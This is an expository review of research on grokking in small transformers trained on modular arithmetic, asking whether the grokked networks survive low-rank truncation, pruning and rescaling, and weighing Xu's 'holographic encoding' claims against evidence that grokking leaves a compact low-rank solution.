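# Can Grokked Networks Be Compressed? Low-Rank Truncation, Pruning and Rescaling

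## Grokking and the three ways of shrinking a trained network

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early, does no better than guessing on new examples for a long time, and then starts to get them right well after most people would have stopped training. In the standard small test case, a network learns to add two whole numbers modulo 97, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 97. By the end of training, it answers essentially every pair correctly, but it uses a few hundred thousand adjustable numbers, called weights, to carry out this simple rule.

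Published results disagree about how much of a grokked network can be removed before its answers go wrong. Xu found in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) and again in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) that grokked networks resist the ordinary kinds of compression. Mehendale and Chopra, however, found in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) that a small part of each weight matrix contains the whole solution.

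### Modular addition and the long delay

Modular addition works like a clock, which counts modulo 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, which gives 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs, each with one right answer out of 97. The experimenter picks some pairs at random for training (half in Xu's experiments, 30% in Mehendale and Chopra's) and keeps the rest for testing. For each pair, the network scores all 97 possible answers, and the highest-scoring one counts as its answer. "Chance" in this literature means the accuracy of random guessing, which is 1 in 97, or about 1%.

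Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who first reported and named the effect in *Grokking*, gave each number to the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network could learn about 5 only from the equations containing it, a task they compared to solving a Sudoku. They used a two-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind today's language models. In their best-known run, they trained it on half of the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

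The delay depends on the task and the amount of training data. Power and colleagues saw it mostly when the training set was close to the smallest that still let the network generalise. With more data, the two accuracy curves rose roughly together. On one task, multiplying permutations, when the training set held about 25–30% of the data, removing another 1% lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. Networks trained on a few other operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, never generalised within the time allowed. The effect also occurs outside neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves.

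Researchers date grokking by its onset, the first training step at which test accuracy passes a set threshold. The threshold is 90% in Xu's work on multi-task grokking and 95% in Mehendale and Chopra's.

### Weight decay

Most of these experiments rely on weight decay, a pull towards zero that acts on every weight at every training step. The usual training procedure is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017). Its update for a weight θ is

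θ(new) = θ − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · θ.

Here η is the learning rate, and m is a running average of the gradient, which is the rate at which the error rises as the weight grows. Subtracting m therefore moves the weight towards a smaller error. The quantity √v is a running estimate of the gradient's size, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term is the weight decay, with strength λ. Because it is not divided by √v, it shrinks all weights at the same rate, regardless of their gradients.

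With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, common choices in grokking experiments, the decay term multiplies each weight by 0.999 per step. A weight that receives no gradient from the training loss shrinks to 2% of its size in 4,000 steps. This decay is strong compared with that of large language models, for which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as typical.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tracked the effect of weight decay over time in a network that learned addition modulo 113. The network memorised for the first 1,400 steps. From then until about step 9,400, it developed a general method while test accuracy stayed flat. Weight decay removed the memorised answers between steps 9,400 and 14,000, and test accuracy jumped only in this cleanup phase. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce,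 Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern on a simpler problem, in which only the first three digits of a thirty-digit string matter. The weights on the irrelevant digits shrank smoothly, and accuracy jumped when the last of them were gone.

It is less clear whether grokking strictly needs weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some form of regularisation (a general name for restraints on a network, such as weight decay). When Xu trained one network on addition and multiplication together, addition grokked after about 13,000 steps at λ = 1 and about 98,000 at λ = 0.1, but never at λ = 0. Yet the million-step run by Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay.

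### Matrices as sums of simple pieces

A network keeps most of its weights in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. The one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which Mehendale and Chopra adopted, has four kinds:

- an embedding, which is a table with one row of 128 numbers for each input symbol
- attention matrices, which bring the information about a and b together in one place
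- the input and output matrices of an MLP, a block of 512 simple units called neurons
- an unembedding, which turns the final 128 numbers into scores for the candidate answers

Together they hold roughly 220,000 weights.

The simplest matrix is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Every entry is then the product of one number from the column and one from the row. Such a matrix has rank one: it responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern into its output. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix W as a sum of pieces of this kind,

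W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The columns u₁, u₂, … have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the rows v₁ᵀ, v₂ᵀ, …. These are the singular directions. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the size of each piece. The rank of W is the number of singular values above zero.

**Low-rank truncation** keeps the k largest pieces and discards the rest. The result is as close to the original as any matrix of rank k can be, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Each piece of a 512 × 128 matrix takes 640 numbers to store, so ten pieces take 6,400, while the whole matrix takes 65,536. Truncation saves space only if k is small enough. For a square matrix 128 wide, 64 pieces already take as many numbers as the original.

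A matrix's energy, or squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of its entries. This equals the sum of its squared singular values, so we can measure the share of energy in the top k pieces.

The second measure is the effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in *The Effective Rank* as a smooth version of the rank. Ordinary rank is of little use for trained networks because noise keeps nearly every singular value above zero. The effective rank is e to the power H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the shares pᵢ, and each share is a singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank only if all the non-zero singular values are equal. Multiplying the matrix by a non-zero constant doesn't change it. Roy and Vetterli illustrate it with a 4 × 4 matrix of correlations between signals. At a correlation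 of 0.9 the rank is still 4, but by their formula the effective rank is only about 1.5. By contrast, one of Mehendale and Chopra's networks starts training with a random 128 × 194 matrix whose effective rank is 114.6, close to the maximum of 128.

### Three operations on one small matrix

For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has singular values 4 and 2. It is the sum of two pieces, the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its energy is 3² + 1² + 1² + 3² = 20, or equivalently 4² + 2² = 20. The singular values' shares of their total are 2/3 and 1/3, which gives an effective rank of 1.89. Truncation to rank one keeps only the first piece, which has 80% of the energy.

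**Magnitude pruning** sets the individual entries smallest in absolute value to zero, keeping, for example, the largest half. **Uniform scaling** multiplies every entry by the same constant, such as 0.95. We can see how each operation affects an answer by giving the small matrix the input (1, 0) and taking the position of the larger of its two outputs as the answer.

| Operation | Rows of the result | Energy | Effective rank | Outputs for input (1, 0) |
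|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1), (1, 3) | 20 | 1.89 | 3 and 1 |
| Truncation to rank one | (2, 2), (2, 2) | 16 | 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Pruning the smaller half | (3, 0), (0, 3) | 18 | 2 | 3 and 0 |
| Scaling by 0.95 | (2.85, 0.95), (0.95, 2.85) | 18.05 | 1.89 | 2.85 and 0.95 |

Truncation keeps four fifths of the energy but removes all the information about which output should win, because that information was in the smaller piece. Pruning does no harm here and raises the effective rank. The opposite happens with a matrix whose four entries are all 2. Truncation to rank one changes nothing, while pruning half the entries removes half the energy. So the share of energy that survives is a poor guide to what still works, and a matrix that tolerates one of the operations may not tolerate the others.

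In a real network, one can shrink either the final weights or the weight change, which is the final weights minus the random initial weights. Xu writes the change as Δθ and defines scaling as θ(initial) + s · Δθ, with s = 0.95 or 1.05. Pruning an entry of the final weights sets that weight to zero, while pruning an entry of the change returns the weight to its random initial value.

### How the networks add

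Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network trained on modular addition and found how it computes the answer, so we can estimate how much capacity a solution needs. They worked modulo 113, while the account below uses 97.

The numbers 0 to 96 can be spaced evenly around a circle. Adding two numbers modulo 97 then means adding their angles, since a full turn ends where it began. The sequence can also go around the circle more than once. At frequency k, each number is k/97 of a turn past the previous one, an angle of ω = 2πk/97, so the number a sits at the angle ωa. The network uses a handful of these frequencies and proceeds as follows.

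1. The embedding turns a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa) for each frequency in use, and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply and combine these waves according to the school identities cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb) and sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb). The network now has the position of the sum on each circle.
3. For every candidate answer c, the output matrices form cos(ω(a + b − c)), which equals cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc). As c runs over fixed values, this takes only multiplication by fixed numbers, which is what a matrix does.
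4. The score of c is the sum of these cosines over all the frequencies.

When c is the right answer, the angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines take different values below 1 and partly cancel.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong one 0.998, a margin of only 0.002. If we add up the waves for the frequencies 1, 10, 22 and 35, chosen arbitrarily, the right answer scores 4 and no wrong answer scores above 2.72, so the margin grows to 1.28. A single wave with a very large amplitude could also widen the margin, but it would need large weights, which weight decay penalises. Pearce and colleagues give this as the reason trained networks end up using several frequencies.

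The network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Deleting any one of them from the output scores raised the error sharply. Keeping only these five reduced the error by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise.

The method determines how many directions an embedding needs. The row for the number a is a sum over frequencies of cos(ωa) times one fixed list of 128 numbers plus sin(ωa) times another. Across the whole table, each frequency therefore contributes two rank-one pieces, a column of cosines times a row and a column of sines times a row. Both are needed because the cosine takes the same value for 5 and for 92. Two frequencies can't share a piece because their waves are at right angles to each other, as Varma and colleagues point out in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). Each frequency therefore needs two directions of its own.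 With four frequencies, about the number that Mehendale and Chopra count in their transformers' embeddings, the predicted rank is 8 out of a possible 97.

At the output end, five frequencies should also give ten directions in the combined matrix that maps the neurons to the scores. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt that matrix from ten waves with an error below 0.55% of its norm. Keeping only those ten directions of the neurons' activity halved the network's error, while removing only those ten made the network do worse than uniform guessing.

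Multiplication, which also appears in Xu's experiments, can be rewritten as addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, relabelled the numbers by exponent and found the same waves, at four frequencies. The embedding's effective rank was 10.3, above the eight directions that four frequencies can use. Effective rank never exceeds rank, so some of the trained embedding must lie outside the waves, and the rule of two directions per frequency describes only the ideal solution.

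An embedding built from four frequencies has low rank, but nearly all of its 12,416 entries are non-zero because a wave is rarely exactly zero. In theory, then, the Fourier solution is well suited to low-rank truncation, but it is much less clear that it suits pruning individual entries.

### Why one would expect a grokked network to compress

A network that has moved from memorising every pair to using a rule ought to have spare capacity, because the rule takes less room to store than the full table. For addition modulo 67, Pearce and colleagues placed the numbers on a circle by hand and trained only the rest of the network, five neurons with 20 weights between them, which was enough for perfect accuracy. The network of 3,216 weights that they had trained from scratch turned out to use the same algorithm. Weight decay should also help, since it shrinks weights that are not needed to fit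 the training data. Much larger models have been compressed too. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) shrinks language models by truncating each weight matrix and then correcting some of the damage. But compressibility can vary even within one model. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent trained first to model its environment and then to act scored 87.0 on familiar tasks. Cutting the weight change from the first stage to rank one lowered the score to 77.6, while the same cut to the change from the second stage lowered it to 43.8.

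## The case that grokked networks cannot be compressed

Xu came to the opposite conclusion by studying networks that learn several operations at once. In two papers from February 2026, Xu argues that a few directions are enough to describe the path such a network's weights take during training, but that the final weights work only as a whole, so one can't remove much from any matrix without losing the correct answers.

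### Several tasks in one network

In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu trained some two-layer transformers on both addition and multiplication modulo 97, and others on those two tasks and x² + y². The tasks share the transformer layers, which Xu calls the trunk. Each task also has its own head, a 97 × 128 matrix that turns the trunk's output into scores for the 97 possible answers. The two-task networks have about 303,000 weights and the three-task networks about 315,000. Unlike the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, they all use LayerNorm, which brings each list of 128 numbers to a standard mean and spread before it enters the next layer. Xu trained both kinds of network at six weight decays from 0 to 1.0, with three runs at each. Each run used a different random seed, which fixes random choices such as the initial weights.

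For *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu kept the three tasks and added larger networks:

- a small one with 2 layers and 315,427 weights
- a medium one with 4 layers and 580,387 weights
- a large one with 4 layers, twice as wide (256 instead of 128), and 2,209,059 weights

Xu trained networks of three sizes at five weight decays (λ) from 0.1 to 1.0, for a total of 15 conditions. Training continued until test accuracy passed 95% on all three tasks. The small network took about 157,000 steps to grok at λ = 0.1 and 25,000 at λ = 1, while the large one took 6,400 at λ = 1. Xu doesn't report how many seeds these experiments used, so each of the 15 results may come from a single run.

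When a network is trained on several tasks, a single trunk has to hold two or three algorithms. These could in principle occupy separate parts of the weights. If they did, some parts of a matrix would matter for addition and others for multiplication, and truncation would damage the tasks one by one.

### Truncating, pruning and scaling the weight change

The compression tests in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* use only the initial and final weights. In the truncation test, Xu kept the 64 largest of the 128 rank-one pieces of each matrix's weight change. Accuracy fell to between 0.8% and 1.1%, the level expected from guessing. With all 128 pieces, which leaves the network unchanged, the network answered 99.6% of the additions and 99.9% of the multiplications correctly. Since rank 64 saves no storage in a square matrix of this width, failure at that rank would rule out any saving from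 truncating the attention matrices.

For the pruning test, Xu kept the largest half of the entries in the weight change and reset the other weights to their initial values. The kept entries held 99.3% of the change's energy, but accuracy was again at chance. It partly recovered only when Xu kept 80% of the entries.

In the scaling test, Xu multiplied the whole weight change by 0.95 or 1.05, without removing any part of it, and measured accuracies between 0.7% and 1.5%.

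The last two tests move the weights only slightly. Leaving out 0.7% of the energy shifts them by √0.007, or about 8%, of the length of the whole change, and scaling shifts them by 5%. If such small shifts can take a network from nearly perfect answers to guessing, the solution must depend on a precise balance among the weights. Xu concludes that grokked solutions are "distributed across all parameters at full rank with no redundancy". In a related experiment during training, removing 10% of the part of the gradient outside the main directions of the training path stopped the networks from grokking.

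The compression results are documented much less thoroughly than the rest of the paper. Xu doesn't state which seed or weight decay they come from, or report how much they vary across runs. The accuracies for addition and multiplication suggest a network trained on two tasks, but it's unclear whether the results come from one network or several.

### Fifteen conditions at rank 64

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* has a fuller version of the truncation test. Xu cut the weight changes of all the trunk's matrices to rank 64 at the same time and left the embeddings and heads at their final values. The table gives the resulting test accuracy, averaged over the three tasks.

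| Weight decay | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.3% | 86.9% | 74.2% |
| 0.2 | 60.6% | 66.0% | 75.3% |
| 0.3 | 21.6% | 37.9% | 70.4% |
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 28.5% | 19.2% |
| 1.0 | 3.5% | 3.3% | 8.2% |

Every one of these networks scored at least 97.9% before truncation, so they all lost accuracy, and at λ = 1 they lost nearly all of it. But the results don't support a general collapse to chance. The mean accuracy is 43%, seven of the 15 are above 60%, and the lowest is three times chance. Yet in the introduction to the same paper, Xu gives the mean accuracy at rank 64 as about 1%. Xu also writes that accuracy stays at chance up to rank 50 and starts to recover only around rank 80 to 100, which can't be true of a network that already scores 87% at rank 64.

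Weight decay may explain most of the disagreement between the two papers. At λ = 1, the accuracies in the table are close to the 0.8–1.1% that Xu reported earlier, and Xu used λ = 1 for several of the detailed experiments in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*. The earlier test also seems to have covered every matrix, including the embeddings and heads, which would make it slightly harsher. "Chance at rank 64" then fairly describes networks trained with strong weight decay, but not grokked networks in general.

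The large network's results are another difficulty for Xu's view. The network is 256 wide, so truncating to rank 64 keeps only a quarter of the possible directions in its square matrices, compared with half in the smaller networks. It still answered 70–75% of the questions correctly at the three lowest weight decays. If grokked solutions used the full rank of every matrix, the large network should have lost more accuracy than the small one, but at λ = 0.3 it lost far less.

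In the table, accuracy at rank 64, averaged over the three sizes, falls from 76% with weight decay λ = 0.1 to 5% with λ = 1. This is surprising, because a stronger pull towards zero should leave fewer weights that the network doesn't need. Xu checked whether stronger weight decay spreads the energy over more directions, and it doesn't. In all 15 conditions, the average trunk matrix needed 44–52% of its directions to hold 90% of the energy and 77–80% to hold 99%. Xu infers that weight decay changes which pieces the network relies on. With strong decay, the information that decides the answers would sit in the small pieces, which truncation removes first. As the 2 × 2 example showed, this is possible even when the large pieces hold most of the energy.

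However, those energy figures are similar to those of a random matrix. A square matrix of independent random entries needs about 51% of its directions for 90% of the energy and about 77% for 99%. The similarity may be partly because weight decay shrinks the initial weights to almost nothing early in training, as Mehendale and Chopra point out for λ = 1, so subtracting them adds a random matrix to what the network has learned.

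Xu also ran the reverse test, truncating the heads to rank 64 and leaving the trunk unchanged. Accuracy stayed above 99% in every condition, and Xu calls the heads highly compressible. This result locates the damage in the trunk. But each head is a 97 × 128 matrix with rank at most 97, so truncating to rank 64 keeps about two thirds of the maximum rank, and the test doesn't show how much further a head could be compressed.

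### Rebuilding a network from its training path

Xu's argument also depends on a method that succeeds where the others fail, because if every method failed, the solution might simply be complicated. That method is trajectory reconstruction, which uses the weights saved during training as well as the final ones.

Xu saved all the weights every 100 or 200 steps. Each checkpoint is then one long list of numbers, about 303,000 of them for a network with two tasks. For each run, Xu took up to 100 checkpoints, subtracted the initial weights from each, stacked the results as the rows of one large matrix and computed its SVD. This gives directions v₁, v₂, …, ordered by how much of the movement during training they account for. Each of them has one entry for every weight in the network, so moving along it changes all the matrices together in fixed proportions. The rebuilt network is

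θ(k) = θ(initial) + (v₁ᵀΔθ)v₁ + (v₂ᵀΔθ)v₂ + … + (vₖᵀΔθ)vₖ.

The number vᵢᵀΔθ in each bracket is how far the final network lies from the initial one along direction i.

Very few directions are enough for a grokked network to reach high accuracy. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu found that networks with two tasks needed 5 to 10 directions for every task to pass 90% test accuracy, and networks with three tasks needed 3 to 8. These counts cover five weight decays with three seeds each, or 30 networks in all, which makes them the best replicated of Xu's results on compression. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu rebuilt the trunk from five directions and measured accuracies of 93.5% to 99.4% in the 15 conditions where truncation to rank 64 had given 3% to 87%. Recovering the last few per cent can take many more directions; two of the large networks needed over 30 to reach 99%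 of their original accuracy, mainly because of the x² + y² task.

A comparison with pruning shows why Xu finds this striking. For one two-task network at λ = 1, the first five directions account for 99.4% of the variance along the training path, and the network rebuilt from them gets 68% of the additions and 84% of the multiplications right. The pruned network kept 99.3% of the energy in the weight change but performed at chance. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that the size of an error matters less than whether it preserves the proportions between matrices.

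The detailed figures for seed 42 show accuracy climbing steadily in several networks, whereas Xu describes it as staying near chance until the number of directions reaches the threshold and then jumping. In the two-task network at λ = 0.1, for example, accuracy on addition rises through 10%, 14%, 37%, 51%, 64%, 77%, 83%, 88% and 91% as the number of directions increases from one to nine.

Xu's two papers also give conflicting accounts of what the leading directions do. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, they are a scaffold left over from memorising, and the first three contribute nothing to generalisation. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, the first two directions give the coarse form of the solution, with about 40–60% accuracy, and the next three refine it. The measured accuracies fit the second account better. With three directions, the three-task network at λ = 1 and seed 42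 already gets 74% of the additions, 89% of the multiplications and 95% of the sums of squares right.

Trajectory reconstruction is also doubtful as a form of compression. Xu suggests that the initial weights, three to five directions and their coefficients would describe a grokked network compactly. This holds only if the directions are already available, because each one contains as many numbers as the network has weights. For the small network, five directions take 1.58 million numbers, while the weights take 315,427.

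We should also expect some success because the final network is the end point of the path. A single direction pointing straight from the initial weights to the final ones would rebuild the network perfectly, whatever the path looked like. Xu found that the directions with the most movement come close to doing the same, which is more a fact about the path than about the final matrices.

Even so, the path does seem to be simple. A random walk also has a large share of its variance in one direction, so a high share is weak evidence by itself. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, compared random walks with the paths of attention weights in networks trained on a single task. In the grokking runs, the leading direction held 68–83% of the variance, 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random walks.

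### Looking for the same directions without the path

Xu used a joint SVD to test whether a few directions that span all the matrices and can rebuild the trunk could be found from the final weights alone. The small network's trunk has 12 matrices, and the larger trunks have 24. Xu flattened each matrix's weight change into a row, padded the shorter rows with zeros, stacked the rows and computed the SVD of the stack. Keeping half of the components gave accuracies between 0.9% and 10.6%. For the large network at λ = 0.1, 20 of the 24 components gave 48%, and only the full 24, which lose nothing, gave 99%.

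Xu takes this to mean that the matrices do depend on each other, but in a way that only the training path reveals. The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Stacking the matrices compares them entry by entry, so the third number in the seventh row of one attention matrix lines up with the third number in the seventh row of another. There is no reason for these entries to be related, since the two matrices have different functions. If the rows have nothing in common, dropping half of the pieces is about as drastic as resetting half of the trunk's matrices to their initial values, which would be expected to break the network. Joint SVD therefore rules out only one, unlikely kind of shared structure.

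### Holographic encoding

Xu calls the combined finding **holographic encoding**. A grokked solution, in Xu's terms, has low rank globally, because a few directions are enough to reconstruct the whole network, but full rank locally, because truncating the individual matrices fails. The name is a little misleading, because a real hologram is redundant and a fragment of it still shows the whole picture, only less sharply. Xu argues that a grokked network also spreads its information throughout, but without redundancy.

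Xu explains the idea by comparing the three to five trajectory directions to a building's blueprint, and the entries of the weight matrices to its bricks. The blueprint takes a few pages, while the building consists of millions of bricks, each in its place. Removing bricks to save material will bring the building down, however simple the blueprint is.

Xu is right that a training path can have few directions while the weight matrices have high rank. Suppose a network has one 128 × 128 matrix, and training moves it in a straight line from zero to the identity matrix, which passes every input through unchanged. The path has a single direction, so trajectory reconstruction with k = 1 is perfect. But the identity matrix has 128 equal singular values, so truncating it to rank 64 removes half of the directions in its input, and no choice of which half to keep is better than any other.

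*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) gives a three-step argument for why this should happen in trained networks generally. It starts from the Jacobian J, the table of how strongly each output responds to each weight.

1. Gradient descent turns errors in the outputs into changes in the weights by multiplying them by Jᵀ, the transpose of the Jacobian.
2. If training mostly corrects errors that follow a few patterns q₁, …, qₖ, then all the updates are combinations of Jᵀq₁, …, Jᵀqₖ. The path therefore has only k dimensions.
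3. Each Jᵀq has an entry for every weight. For a generic J, meaning one with no special structure, the part of it that falls in any one matrix has full rank.

The third step is the weak one, because it assumes a generic Jacobian and therefore assumes that the network lacks the structure that would make it compressible. The Jacobian of a network that does modular addition has special structure. The gradient for a matrix is a sum over the training examples, and each example contributes a column of error signals times a row of inputs to that matrix. The rank of the sum can't exceed the number of directions that the inputs span. In a network that represents numbers by a handful of waves, the inputs to most matrices lie mainly in a few directions, so the gradients should have low rank too.

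Xu adds a second contrast, between the network's computations and its weights. To test whether the three tasks use separate machinery, Xu found the ten directions in which the gradient for one task varied most and removed them from the final weights. Accuracy on that task dropped by 10 to 35 percentage points, while the other two stayed within one point of their original scores. Xu summarises this in a selectivity index,

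(damage to the task itself − mean damage to the others) / (damage to the task itself + mean damage to the others),

which equals 1 if only the intended task suffers. With 20 points of damage to addition and 0.2 to the others, for instance, it is 0.98. The index was above 0.96 in all 15 conditions, although Xu also gives values of 0.65 to 0.88 for the interior of the trunk. By contrast, removing any one of the first three trajectory directions ruined all three tasks. Xu concludes that the tasks are separate in the network's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) but inseparable in its weights.

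This conclusion doesn't quite follow from the experiment. As Xu describes it, the procedure removes directions from the weights and damages one task at a time. So some directions in weight space belong to single tasks, and the gradients reveal them. Xu has shown only that neither the SVD of a matrix nor the main directions of the training path identify them.

Xu suggests that, because of holographic encoding, LoRA may fail for networks that have grokked. LoRA is a common method for adapting language models, and it restricts the change in each weight matrix to low rank. If Xu is right about the encoding, researchers who study one matrix at a time would miss how the network works, and editing a few matrices would be a poor way to remove a dangerous capability from a model.

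### What Xu concedes, and when the networks were measured

Xu's experiments all use arithmetic modulo 97 in small transformers. Xu notes that larger models trained on natural language may have quite different weights, that tasks without an exact algorithm may not lead to holographic encoding, and that the three chosen operations may have unusually symmetric solutions. Trajectory reconstruction also needs the training checkpoints, which are not available for pre-trained models. Xu leaves open whether the method's directions can be found from the final weights alone.

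Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, sees no conflict between Xu's findings and the low effective ranks that many grokked networks reach. A few large singular values can hold most of a matrix's weight while the small ones are still necessary, because a low effective rank doesn't mean they are zero. This is mathematically true, and it would make the two sides' measurements compatible. But it doesn't describe the weight changes that Xu truncated, whose energy is spread over half, or nearly half, of the available directions.

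Truong's experiments raise the question of how long after grokking a network should be measured, which Xu doesn't discuss. Truong tracked the effective rank of the embedding in two transformers that were identical except that one had LayerNorm. By the time each network grokked, 87% of the total fall in effective rank had happened in the one without LayerNorm, but only 25% in the one with it. Xu's transformers all have LayerNorm, and in the 15 conditions of *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* training ended soon after the last task grokked. If the trunk behaves like the embedding, which Truong's comparison doesn't establish, Xu truncated these networks before most of their compression happened.

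## The case that grokking leaves a compact solution

Several groups had studied grokking networks before Xu truncated any, and they saw the networks become simpler. They wanted to explain why generalisation arrives so late, not to save storage. They measured simplicity by how much memorised material remains, the size of the weights, effective rank, or the length of a compressed file. Mehendale and Chopra then tested more directly how many directions of each matrix a grokked transformer needs.

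### How the memorised answers disappear

Nanda and colleagues identified the cleanup phase with two measurements, both of which treat the network's scores as a sum of waves over the inputs. The restricted loss is the error after keeping only the waves at the five frequencies of the final solution. The excluded loss is the error on the training pairs after removing those waves. The removal should do little harm to a memorised table, which should be spread over all the frequencies, but a network that uses those waves to add should fail.

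The excluded loss rose throughout the long stretch before the cleanup, so the network was already replacing memorised answers with waves while its test accuracy stayed flat. During the cleanup, the sum of the squared weights fell sharply and the embedding's energy became concentrated in fewer frequencies. The network therefore held two solutions to the same training problem for a while, until weight decay removed the memorised one.

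*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, by Varma and colleagues, gives a reason why a generalising solution replaces the memorised one. A circuit, in their usage, is a part of the network that computes scores from the inputs by itself. It is efficient if it needs only small weights to produce large scores, and weight decay favours efficient circuits. A memorising circuit must store each added training pair, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit already gets the new pairs right. Grokking follows if the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

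It matters for compression whether the memorising circuit vanishes or only shrinks. Varma and colleagues studied this in a simplified model with two circuits whose scores add up. The generalising circuit has strength w_G and the memorising one has strength w_M, and only the total w_G + w_M affects the training loss. Doubling all the weights in κ successive layers multiplies the scores by 2 to the power κ, so the weights grow only as the κ-th root of the strength. Weight decay then penalises

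P_G² · w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² · w_M^(2/κ),

where P_G and P_M are the sizes of the weights that each circuit needs at strength 1. Suppose P_G = 1 and P_M = 2. If κ = 1, the cheapest way to reach a given total is to split it 4 to 1, so a fifth of the score still comes from memorising. If κ is 2 or more, it is cheapest to drop the memorising circuit altogether.

Transformers have more than two layers of weights, which favours complete removal, but the model is too simple to show whether removal is complete in practice. Varma and colleagues trained a real network on a dataset near the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, and test accuracy rose late and stopped at 83%. They call this semi-grokking and attribute it to a mixture of the two circuits. They also made a grokked network return to memorising by training it further on a much smaller dataset. We should therefore expect a clean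 solution only with enough training data.

This theory is about the size of the weights, and small weights can still have full rank, as in an identity matrix multiplied by 0.01. But weight decay does favour low rank when two matrices A and B act one after the other. Mehendale and Chopra point to the inequality

‖A‖² + ‖B‖² ≥ 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …),

where the left side is the energy of the two matrices and the σs are the singular values of their product AB. A product with a single singular value of 10 and a product with a hundred singular values of 1 both have an energy of 100. The singular values add up to 10 in one case and 100 in the other, so weight decay makes the spread-out product ten times as expensive. In a transformer, this applies only roughly, because some of the matrices have a nonlinear step between them.

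### Effective rank falls as test accuracy rises

*Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tracked the singular values of every weight matrix during grokking, using almost the same one-layer transformer and addition task as Nanda and colleagues. With 30% of the pairs for training and weight decay λ = 1, all the matrices moved towards low rank together, just as the test loss dropped. Without weight decay, on the same data, the network neither generalised nor developed low rank.

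Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because low rank and generalisation also occurred together without it. When trained on 90% of the pairs with no weight decay, the network generalised and had low-rank weights from early in training. Yunis and colleagues also trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and these ended with higher rank than networks trained on the true labels.

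Their "effective rank" is the entropy H divided by the ordinary rank, instead of e to the power H, so a fall from 100 equally important directions to 10 only halves the value.

In an updated version of this work, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) found a similar transition to low rank when a 12-layer network grokked on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. There is no known simple formula for recognising digits, so the fall in rank doesn't depend on having a task that can be solved with waves.

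Yunis also truncated four larger networks that had not grokked: an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. At each point in training, he removed the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last. The loss stayed close to that of the full network. Xu's truncation to rank 64 also kept half the directions in the smaller networks, but it did great damage. So removing half the directions from nearly all the matrices does not always ruin a network. If Xu's results hold, they need an explanation specific to those networks or to the way Xu truncated them.

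### A shorter description of the weights

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured simplicity by the size of a compressed file. They based this measure on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No method can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on it.

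Compressing the raw weights with bzip2, a standard compression program, gave almost the same file size throughout training. Much of the information in the weights is noise from the random initialisation and from training itself, and noise doesn't compress. DeMoss and colleagues therefore removed as much of it as they could before compressing:

1. They truncated each matrix, keeping just enough of the largest singular values to make up a chosen share of the total. They left a matrix whole if truncation would not save any numbers.
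2. They rounded the remaining numbers to multiples of a chosen step.
3. They accepted the result only if the training loss had changed by less than a set tolerance.
4. They compressed it with bzip2, and searched for the share and the step that gave the smallest file.

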